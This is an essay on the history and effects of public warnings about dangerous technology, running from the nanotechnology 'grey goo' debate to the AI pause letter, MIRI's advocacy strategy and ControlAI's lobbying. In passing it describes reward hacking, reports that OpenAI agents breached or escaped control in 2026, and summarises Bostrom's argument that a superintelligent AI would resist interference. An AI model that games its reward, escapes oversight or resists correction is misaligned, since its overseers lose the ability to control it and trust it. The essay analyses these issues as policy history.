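Smalley also made a technical argument in an exchange with Drexler that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. He maintained that mechanical "fingers" could not place atoms one at a time, because they would be too fat and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. Smalley ended by telling Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children", which suggests that chemistry was not Smalley's only concern. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, a study of the debate, Sarah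 Kaplan and Joanna Radin blame magazines and other media on the edge of science for turning an uncertain question into a dispute between two irreconcilable camps. They think the resulting controversy influenced research agendas.

The gray goo scenario may have faded partly because Drexler, its inventor, stopped believing that it was the main danger. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators, because machines fixed in a factory would be more efficient and could not run wild. They worried more about deliberate misuse.

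Much the same happened in Britain. After newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. In their 2004 report, the academies set self-replicating machines aside as too remote to regulate. They recommended research into whether loose nanoparticles were toxic, and precautions until the answer was known. The fear of "grey goo", a phrase Prince Charles said he had never used, had helped to produce a serious inquiry into a more immediate hazard.

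### An act of Congress and two university centres

Joy's question reached Congress in April 2003, when a House committee held a hearing on nanotechnology's societal implications. The witnesses included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, and Christine Peterson, president of the institute Drexler had founded. That December, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). It ordered a one-time study of how to develop nanotechnology responsibly, and the first topic listed was "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into nature.

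This is the best evidence that the essay influenced anything official. Bennett and Sarewitz see the act's social provisions as a response to the public debate that began around the time Joy published. The staff who drafted the act also told them about more ordinary motives. A single representative wanted the passage about AI that exceeds human intelligence. Another gave her support in exchange for a requirement to consult the public. Senate staff pushed for a national centre because the committee's senior Democrat came from South Carolina, whose university hoped to win it.

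The law raised the question of self-replicating machines, but the summary of the review Congress had ordered, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), does not mention them. The review's analysis of responsible development concentrated on environmental, health and safety research, and the summary recommends more of it. The reviewers found that molecules could feasibly assemble themselves into simple materials but were unlikely to form complicated ones, since errors multiply with the number of parts. They had seen no experiments that would allow a reliable prediction about the more ambitious kinds of molecular manufacturing, and they recommended doing some. The official position in 2006 was therefore that nobody knew whether these would work, a much weaker claim than Smalley's "never".

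The NSF eventually funded two centres, and South Carolina won neither. Arizona State University received $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million, according to Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology*. Five years later the NSF renewed both, with $6.5 million for Arizona State (the university's *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*) and almost $6.1 million for Santa Barbara (the university's *UCSB To Receive $6 Million Renewal Grant to Fund Center for Nanotechnology*). The four awards total about $24 million.

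This money did produce a body of research. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *Research Network Emergence*, found 1,760 publications on social aspects of nanotechnology from 1990 to early 2013. The Arizona centre contributed to 292 of them, which attracted 14 per cent of all the citations, and its researchers had co-authors in 22 countries. Youtie and colleagues conclude that the centre was central to a real network of scholars. However, they carried out the study as part of an assessment of the centre, and two of the four were affiliated with the centre's university, so they were not fully independent. They also cite less encouraging evidence that, in the early years, social scientists writing about nanotechnology were more likely to cite scientists and visionaries than one another. A later study found them working in separate silos.

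A count of papers does not show whether anyone developed nanotechnology more safely as a result. The Arizona centre tried to affect the work directly by placing social scientists in laboratories, so that researchers would think about consequences while they could still change course. According to UC Santa Barbara's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment*, historians there wrote about the scanning tunnelling microscope and about how microelectronics had served as a template for nanotechnology. One of them, W. Patrick McCray, published a book on Drexler and other "visioneers" about a decade after Joy's essay.

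The NSF stopped funding the centres in 2016. NISE Net, a network of science museums and universities, reported that more than 100 people from ten countries came to a conference in Arizona to mark the end of the grant. The scholars' international society had already replaced "Nanoscience" in its name with "New", and now studies emerging technologies in general. So the scholars and their methods continued after the funding ended, but nanotechnology as a separate subject for social scientists depended heavily on one funder. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* notes that the act had authorised spending only up to 2008, although many of its provisions have no end date.

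### Fifty years of warnings about thinking machines

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under human control and doing what people intend. People warned about AI for half a century before anyone offered much money for this research, whereas in nanotechnology the grants came within months of the famous warning.

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*. He pointed out that machines may act too fast for people to correct them. If we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he argued, we had better be quite sure we have given it the purpose we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than itself and so set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided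 it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so it was not a call for restraint.

Neither paper started a field, even though both authors were eminent and Wiener published in *Science*, one of the most prominent journals. No funder was offering grants for the problem, no university was hiring people to work on it, and there was nothing to experiment on. Later researchers often quoted both men, so the papers became useful after a field had formed for other reasons.

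Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI. He soon decided that such an AI would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to make it "friendly", and the institute turned to that problem. His essays and blog posts gradually attracted a few donors, along with programmers and mathematicians, some of whom became early safety researchers. Jaan Tallinn, who later backed the pause letter, became a funder after reading Yudkowsky in 2009, when no AI system was frightening. In those years Yudkowsky mainly wanted research and funding for it, and he didn't publicly demand an international halt until much later.

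The subject became respectable in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI much smarter than people could pursue almost any goal, that nearly all goals would give it reasons to resist interference, and that people had to work out how to control it before building it. Elon Musk recommended the book that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

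### A letter that asked nobody to stop

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI in Puerto Rico, and published an open letter recommending more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". A longer document listed questions to work on, from verifying software to keeping control of very capable systems. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and that July the institute awarded 37 of them a total of about $7 million. The foundation Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million because Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals.

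This is the best-documented link between a public letter and a research field in this history. The same organisation published the letter, found the donor and chose the projects within seven months. Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated in 2017 that yearly spending on AI safety rose from less than $2 million in 2014 to $6–7 million in 2016. Musk might have given the money without the letter, since Bostrom's book had already impressed him. But finding 300 teams of applicants would have been much harder without a public sign that established researchers took the subject seriously.

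AI researchers were happy to support the letter's call for research. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed the letter, as did many academics who did not share Bostrom's fears. Eight years later, Hassabis did not sign the institute's request for a pause. Researchers have more reason to support a call for research, which offers them grants and interesting problems, than a call for restraint, which would require them to give these up.

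In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. After noting the public discussion of Bostrom's scenarios, they wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to study accidents. They described five problems that a graduate student could work on with existing software. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it.

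Nanotechnology's promoters had also replaced a frightening scenario with a manageable one, but the toxicity of nanoparticles has nothing to do with whether machines can replicate. Reward hacking, by contrast, is a small version of the problem Wiener described, in which a machine pursues the purpose we gave it and not the one we meant. So the newcomers could ignore the catastrophe and still do work relevant to it. They also worked at the companies building the technology and began their careers assuming that development would continue. Their research agenda, like the NSF's, did not include the question of whether it should.

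### How large the field has become

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 100 on policy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 he put the numbers at about 600 and 500. He counts organisations that work explicitly on AI safety and estimates the staff of each, so the totals are rough and miss many academics.

Funding has also grown. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million over the following five months for technical safety research. That July the British government's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, announced a £15 million (about $20 million) fund for alignment research. By comparison, two nanotechnology centres shared $24 million over 11 years. Both AI safety sums are tiny beside the roughly $300 billion that four American technology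 companies planned to invest in 2025, mostly in data centres. AI companies also fund their own safety research but do not publish comparable accounts, so nobody can calculate the equivalent of Bennett and Sarewitz's 0.4 per cent.

Much of the growth in AI safety research came before the pause letter. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that the yearly number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, although safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. Its broad definition of safety research includes work by people who would not call themselves safety researchers.

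Surveys by the research group AI Impacts are better evidence, because the respondents had published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 49 per cent thought that society should give AI safety research more priority than it did at the time. The figure was 69 per cent in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and 70 per cent in the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter. Most respondents therefore already held this view before anybody published a prominent demand to halt AI. Because the question was about priority relative to the current level, and budgets rose that year, the steady figure could hide some further change in opinion. But if the letter had converted many AI researchers, the figure should have risen by more than one percentage point.

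### What drew people in

The letter's influence is more likely to show in the fivefold rise in policy staff after 2022. The letter contained a call for government action, and people then took jobs advising governments. But ministers were setting up institutes and hiring at the same time, and the release of GPT-4 was reason enough to do so without the letter. McAleese's two estimates are also three years apart, too far to show whether hiring sped up in April 2023 or a year later.

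There seems to be no published representative survey of why AI safety researchers entered the field, but some well-known scientists have explained their own reasons. Yoshua Bengio says that ChatGPT changed his mind about the danger in the months after its release. He already held that view when he signed the pause letter, so the letter cannot have persuaded him. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI, with about $30 million from donors. Geoffrey Hinton says he became alarmed in early 2023 because of what the newest models could do.

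Famous professors are a poor guide to why other people enter the field. These two had heard the arguments for years, could judge a new model for themselves, and didn't need a grant or a job. A student choosing a thesis topic may depend much more on a book, a blog, a fellowship or a supervisor. Tallinn's case shows that a warning can persuade a donor long before any machine is impressive, and the donor can then fund fellowships. The causes are therefore hard to separate even for one person, who may have read Bostrom at 19, seen GPT-4 at 25 and changed jobs because an institute was hiring.

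A useful survey would ask people when they first thought of working on AI safety, what they had just read or seen, and what made it possible to start. It would also need to cover people who considered the field but went elsewhere, including those the same warnings drew into building AI. Surveying only those who stayed would create the same selection bias as collecting only the warnings that came true.

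Safety research was under way before the demand for a halt, so the demand did not start it. The Future of Life Institute had been paying for safety research for nearly eight years when it published the pause letter, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had helped write the 2015 list of research questions before he signed the letter. Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also did research first, and announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time.

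## How can such a warning do harm?

When Yudkowsky's institute put public communication ahead of research in 2024, it took on a risk that research groups seldom run, since a theorem that nobody uses does little damage. People who are warned of a disaster and then see nothing happen may ignore the next warning, even if it is right.

### Crying wolf

Weather forecasters have the same worry, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Laboratory experiments partly support it. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, some of them with advice. When 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms (38 of 56), people trusted the advice less and followed it less often than when 64% were (29 of 45). The effect was moderate.

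In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had 2,000 UK residents play a game lasting ten "seasons". Each season, players received 500 points and a forecast, then named the most they would pay for protection against extreme weather. Some players saw forecasts that exaggerated the danger and had false alarms in nearly half their seasons, compared with about one in eight for players with accurate forecasts. When a warning came in the last season, the first group offered 305 points on average and the second 330. The difference was small, but false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offers about as much as recent ones did, so the lost trust did not return. The stated probability of extreme weather still affected offers much more than the forecaster's record did.

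Evidence from real storms is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which covers American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of severe weather and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But people's impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict their behaviour. If false alarms do harm by eroding trust, those impressions should matter, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between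 a county's false alarms and its residents' behaviour.

People also don't treat every false alarm as a mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm", most of those who described a predicted event that never came also said, without prompting, whether the warning had been justified. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, most people counted a warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level or overflowed. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* cites the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano, which later assessments judged justified even though no eruption followed. It adds that people stop complying fastest when they take alerts for yes-or-no predictions. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent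 hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't make people less responsive as long as they understand the basis for the warning.

In Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam, the evacuation siren sounded falsely so many times that a resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Unlike a siren, an open letter can state what its signatories fear, how likely they think it is and what would change their minds. The pause letter gave no probabilities, so readers had little to check it against except whether civilisation survived.

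If the laboratories had stopped and nothing bad had happened, the letter's authors could have credited the pause. Since nobody stopped, each year without a disaster is weak evidence against the more urgent versions of their fear. The laboratories' refusal doesn't itself make the warning wrong, and the letter set no date for a disaster.

David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, drew that conclusion in August 2025, when he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Eleven months later, OpenAI disclosed the breach by its agents. People who think like the residents of Kyushu might see that breach as they would a dangerously high river. The wider public still seems to be listening, since most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. But no known survey has measured whether people think the pause letter was mistaken, or whether that makes them doubt later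 warnings.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Mazur judged many past alarms to be false. Hansen and Tickner, in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* (2013), seem to reach a far more reassuring conclusion. They collected 88 cases in which someone had accused a government of regulating something harmless, and checked each against later scientific reviews.

| Verdict | Cases |
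|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Nobody regulated anything | 11 |
| The critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the American programme to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on saccharin, the long delay in approving irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned.

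Most of the cases came from a few publications, several of them by writers who thought governments regulated too much. These writers had every reason to choose the least convincing alarms, so finding so few false ones weakens their case. But this selection also means that the 88 cases are not a representative sample of all warnings and cannot show how often warnings are wrong. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review also labelled highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements.

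The definition of a false alarm matters even more for a warning that its authors expect to fail. Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it, so a rejected warning could never count as false, however mistaken it was. Their table lists the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an "unregulated alarm". Health agencies rejected the claim, which rested on a 1998 study of 12 children, and continued to recommend the vaccine. Large studies found no link. Even so, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

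This is the clearest case here of a refused warning that did harm, and it did so because parents could act on it without the government. Most people who hear a warning about AI have no comparable choice, since they can't halt a training run. A false warning about AI would do most of its harm by influencing the few people who can change what gets built.

### Warnings that attract builders

Szilard helped to start the project that built the atomic bomb before he petitioned against using it. Early in 1939 he privately asked other physicists to stop publishing research on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it published evidence that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Within days, German physicists alerted their government.

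That summer Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. The letter, dated 2 August, said that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. It urged the government to secure a supply of uranium and speed up experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee that October.

Einstein's 1939 letter called for action, not restraint. It shows how powerful people can learn from a warning what a technology could do for them, and then hurry to build it because they fear a dangerous rival. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but by 1942 the German army had given up on building one in time for the war. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

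Einstein may have blamed himself too much. The committee set up in response to his letter began with $6,000 for materials and achieved little. The American project sped up only in the second half of 1941, after a British report had concluded that a bomb was feasible. But the British work grew out of a memorandum by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who were also worried that Germany might build one first. So warnings about a German bomb did make a difference, even if Einstein's letter made little.

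Sam Altman has described something similar in AI. In a February 2023 post, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

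Altman was needling a critic who had been accusing him of endangering everyone, so his "more than anyone else" isn't a careful estimate. But an email that surfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports part of the story. In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

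Altman believed that AI was dangerous and that nobody could stop it. Either belief alone would have been a weaker reason to found a laboratory. A call for restraint that fails in public spreads the first belief and provides evidence for the second, so this harm is especially relevant to people who expect their call to be refused.

Musk reasoned the same way in July 2023 when he launched his own AI company, xAI. He said that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would build it himself and try to do it well. But he had registered the company in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the pause letter appeared, so the letter's failure was not what led him to start it. The letter did harm him by making it easy to say that he wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up.

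Warnings probably attract more builders when few people have heard of the technology. In 2010, when DeepMind's founders were looking for money, hardly any investors took human-level AI seriously, and Yudkowsky's circle was one of the few places to find people who did. By March 2023, ChatGPT had shown the public what the technology could do, and Microsoft had already announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point against critics who blame talk of catastrophe for the investment boom. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the money and the faster development then made people more worried.

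It is unclear how much later AI would have arrived if Yudkowsky had kept quiet. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, which would have drawn in investors anyway. His warnings also led people to become safety researchers, some of whom joined the companies the warnings had helped to start. Yudkowsky himself thinks the founding of OpenAI was a disaster, so by his own standards his early writing may have done great harm.

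### Extinction and the harms of today

Some of the fiercest critics of the March 2023 pause letter thought AI companies needed more regulation. The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four replied that AI was already doing harm by exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few companies, and that a fantasy of all-powerful machines distracted from this. They wanted rules that would make the companies open about their systems and answerable for the results.

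Others soon made the same charge. A *Nature* editorial that June, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Mollman reports that Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the extinction debate "an absurd use of our time and the public's mindspace". Gomez was selling AI systems, so he had a commercial reason to want a calmer conversation, unlike Gebru and her colleagues.

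If warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, those who hear them should worry less about harms such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

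The sample was large enough to make a sizeable distraction effect from headlines very unlikely. But a few headlines are a weak substitute for months of news coverage, and the experiments measured worry. People can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, whereas officials have limited time and money. A minister who spends two days at a summit on catastrophic risk can't spend them on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against the idea that warnings simply distract individuals, but leave open what happens to regulators' attention, expertise and funding.

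The evidence about institutions is only anecdotal. Just before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained that it had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. In February 2025 the British institute that came out of the summit changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Gebru and her colleagues could fairly say they had predicted this, but they would also need to show that the institute's money would otherwise have gone to studying bias. A government worried mainly about national security may never have meant to spend it that way.

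In other places, people have worried about catastrophe and ordinary harms together. The EU's AI Act regulates software that screens job applicants as well as the most powerful models. Sanders's data centre bill used warnings of catastrophe to justify action on nearer harms, such as lost jobs. Researchers could better test whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms by counting the grants and parliamentary hearings on those harms before and after March 2023.

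Warnings about extinction may also distract campaigners from messages that work better. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They find that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They work in campaigning and policy organisations, so they know the problem well but may also favour the approach they already use. If they are right, people who want AI regulated miss a chance to build support each time they use public attention to warn about extinction, even if no other cause suffers.

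### Doomers and bootleggers

A public demand also gives its opponents something to organise against. In June 2023, a week after the statement on extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay comparing the people who warned about AI to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society, while the bootleggers wanted a ban because they would profit from it. *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reports that by November he was attacking the whole "doomer" movement.

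The word "doomer" works against the common knowledge that Tegmark hoped to create. The label associates a professor who signs a letter with cranks, and after the attack on Altman's home, Krishnan used it to associate the whole movement with an arsonist. In Kuran's model, the label lowers the reward for admitting to a worry. It is hard to say whether it has silenced many people, because no known experiment has tested its effect, and senior people at the laboratories were speaking much more openly in 2026 than in 2023.

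Sacks took up the bootlegger half of Andreessen's comparison. In October 2025, after an Anthropic co-founder published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bends the rules to serve itself. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had made the same charge against Amodei's November plan for a federal law.

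Sacks has a point about the incentives. Large companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones can, and limiting how fast everyone develops AI preserves the leader's advantage. But the limits would also bind Anthropic, and Sacks would need to show that the plan burdens small rivals, since the most expensive requirements in such laws usually apply only to developers of the largest models. The charge doesn't fit the pause letter well, because the Future of Life Institute sells no AI, though it fits Musk better. A company can profit from a rule that the public needs, so the charge is a reason to read a proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

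Wealthy opponents seem to respond more to bills than to letters. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped back Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. The pause letter was then more than two years old. Since it appeared, states had been passing AI laws, and in July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against blocking them. Nanotechnology's promoters turned on Bill Joy within months, but he had questioned research that the government was just beginning to fund. A request that everyone expects to fail threatens nobody's revenue, so it is a poor explanation for a fund of that size. The fund can still quote it in advertisements to make a modest bill sound like the first step towards a ban.

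### Has the fear of AI become partisan?

The loss could be larger if one party came to see concern about AI as the other party's cause, because supporters of restraint would then need the other party to win elections. So far this has not happened among American voters. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in earlier surveys. The 2026 Annenberg survey and Boffa and colleagues (2026) also found little division by party.

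Politicians are more divided, but not strictly along party lines. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the two members of Congress proposing to ban superintelligence both sit with the Democrats. But the Republican senator Josh Hawley co-sponsored a 2025 bill to make developers submit advanced systems for federal testing before release, and Steve Bannon signed the call for a ban. The sharper split on the right is between allies of the technology industry and populists who distrust it.

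The pause letter is hard to blame for any of this. After two and a half years of warnings, the gap between the parties in the polls had closed, when it should have grown if warnings alone polarised people. The history of climate change suggests that the messenger matters more. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that Republican voters became sceptical about the climate partly in reaction to the Democratic politicians they kept hearing discuss it in the news.

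Campaigners therefore have a reason to care who promotes their message next. Once Democrats control Congress in January 2027, news about restraining AI will more often feature Democratic committee chairs and a Republican president objecting to them. If Democratic and Republican voters then diverge on the issue, the timing will be evidence that politicians caused the split, although campaigners who had relied on one party to sponsor their demands would share the blame.

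## When is such a warning the right choice?

Campaigners have to decide how much to ask for before they choose who should present the demand. Someone who believes that only a worldwide halt to AI development would prevent a disaster can ask for the halt and expect a refusal, or ask for something smaller, such as outside audits, and have a fair chance of getting it.

### The case for asking for everything

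The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a communications strategy in 2024 that aims to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI everywhere. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window and avoid losing credibility by sounding strange. The manager declined, partly because so many other groups were already following that advice. Many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, the manager wrote, but gave the public a watered-down version. Another diluted message would add little when hardly anyone was giving the full one.

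That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Since then, Yudkowsky and Soares have published their book, more than 50,000 people have signed a call to ban superintelligence, and Sanders has announced a bill to do it. Another blunt warning now adds less than the first ones did.

MIRI also claims that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and can tell when somebody is manipulating them, but it gives no evidence for this, and many successful politicians are good at posing. A narrower version is easier to believe. An official who finds out that a lobbyist for licences privately wants a halt may wonder what else the lobbyist is hiding. MIRI accepts that people may discount what it says or stop inviting it for a while, but it expects to keep a reputation for straight talk and is betting that people will forgive an extreme view sooner than a concealed one.

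MIRI thinks the most important reason is probably the size of the request. A legislator who worries that AI will take jobs has a motive to pay for retraining, but not to seek a treaty with China that closes down an industry. Only someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children", would vote for that and enforce it. This argument is hard to dispute if you want the halt. It gives people who want audits no reason to issue such a warning, because they can point to the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026.

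MIRI said that persuading governments would not be easy but was "the most viable path". This doesn't imply good odds, since a path with a 2 per cent chance is the most viable one if the others have 1 per cent. Staff who discussed the strategy online were gloomier, and called their policy proposals a very long shot. But they do want the halt, and they have prepared in case governments agree to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI. Such a draft also serves the indirect route, since it could be kept until a policy window opens, but a purely symbolic warning wouldn't need treaty text.

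*Our current big stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers write, says that most people who fear AI have done less of this work. The post asks what the world could do if 40 per cent of people were as frightened of losing control of AI as its author is. For example, governments might treat the manufacture of AI chips like uranium enrichment, and somebody would need to know the supply chain well enough to tell them how. Almost nobody on the forum was studying such things. The post recalls that Yudkowsky himself was very pessimistic about AI policy as late as early 2023. Being sure that a warning will be refused therefore has a drawback, since people who are sure of this tend not to plan for its acceptance.

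### What happened when campaigners talked bluntly to legislators

ControlAI, a campaign group, has tried blunt warnings in Britain. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), by the originator of its lobbying plan, reports that experts had told the group it could not talk to politicians about extinction or superintelligence. In little more than a year, its staff briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 backed a campaign that mentioned both and called for binding regulation. Most of the lawmakers had never heard of the danger, so informing them mattered more than persuading them.

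Readers of the post were less impressed. One counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The same reader looked up five of the MPs and found that only one had visibly spoken about superintelligence. Another pointed out that signing a statement is easy, while passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires legislators to believe the argument behind it.

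The 112 signatures refute the claim that politicians can't accept this message. They don't show that it works better than a milder one, because nobody made a smaller request to a similar group of lawmakers. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing on AI may also be more receptive to the subject than those who don't reply.

### The case for working as a moderate

*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) defends smaller requests on different grounds, namely how advocacy affects the advocate's own judgement. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on cheap precautions that AI companies could take and on getting the companies to spend slightly more on them. He leaves open which kind of advocacy achieves more.

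Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know AI well. They notice when he bluffs and attack the weak part of a flimsy argument, so he has to repair it or drop it. He can include all his caveats without losing his audience, and he expects some of these conversations to change his mind. Because he asks for specific things, he also sees whether people do them. People who campaign for a halt mostly address voters and politicians, who know little about AI and give it only brief attention. They learn what grabs attention, but nobody catches their mistakes. Shlegeris thinks the audience has a large effect on how carefully people argue, and that many of these campaigners have become sloppy.

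He qualifies this heavily. He hasn't settled on an overall view, he is excited about many radical projects, and he says the advantage is not a strong reason to think moderates have the better strategy. He also thinks that working inside an AI company, which he does not do, poses substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Yudkowsky replied by listing what respected moderates had believed. He wrote that analysts connected with Open Philanthropy had put the median date for human-level AI at 2050 and the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. In his view, people become moderates by believing agreeable things, and events turn out differently. He got one detail of the 5 per cent estimate wrong, saying it assumed only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would try to build AI that pursues goals. The 80 per cent was the chance of strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system. Other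 researchers corrected him and he accepted the correction, which is the kind of help from well-informed opponents that Shlegeris was recommending.

As another reader pointed out, Yudkowsky's examples are evidence against moderate beliefs more than against moderate requests. Someone can think AI will probably kill everyone and still work on negotiating for better monitoring. A few examples of mistaken moderates don't settle the matter either, since anyone could list mistaken radicals.

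Other objections apply more directly to Shlegeris's argument. Someone who depends on company staff for correction may absorb their view of what is reasonable, because it is hard to think badly of people you meet every week. Small questions also get good feedback partly because they are small. Physicists have an even better-informed audience than Shlegeris does, but that doesn't give someone worried about AI a reason to take up physics.

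It is probably best to get criticism of a warning before publishing it. An open letter goes out once, and most of its readers can't check it. Its authors could show a draft to people at the laboratories who think it is wrong, and still make all their demands. MIRI likewise says in its strategy that it wants highly technical audiences to hold it to a high standard.

### Asking for a pause later

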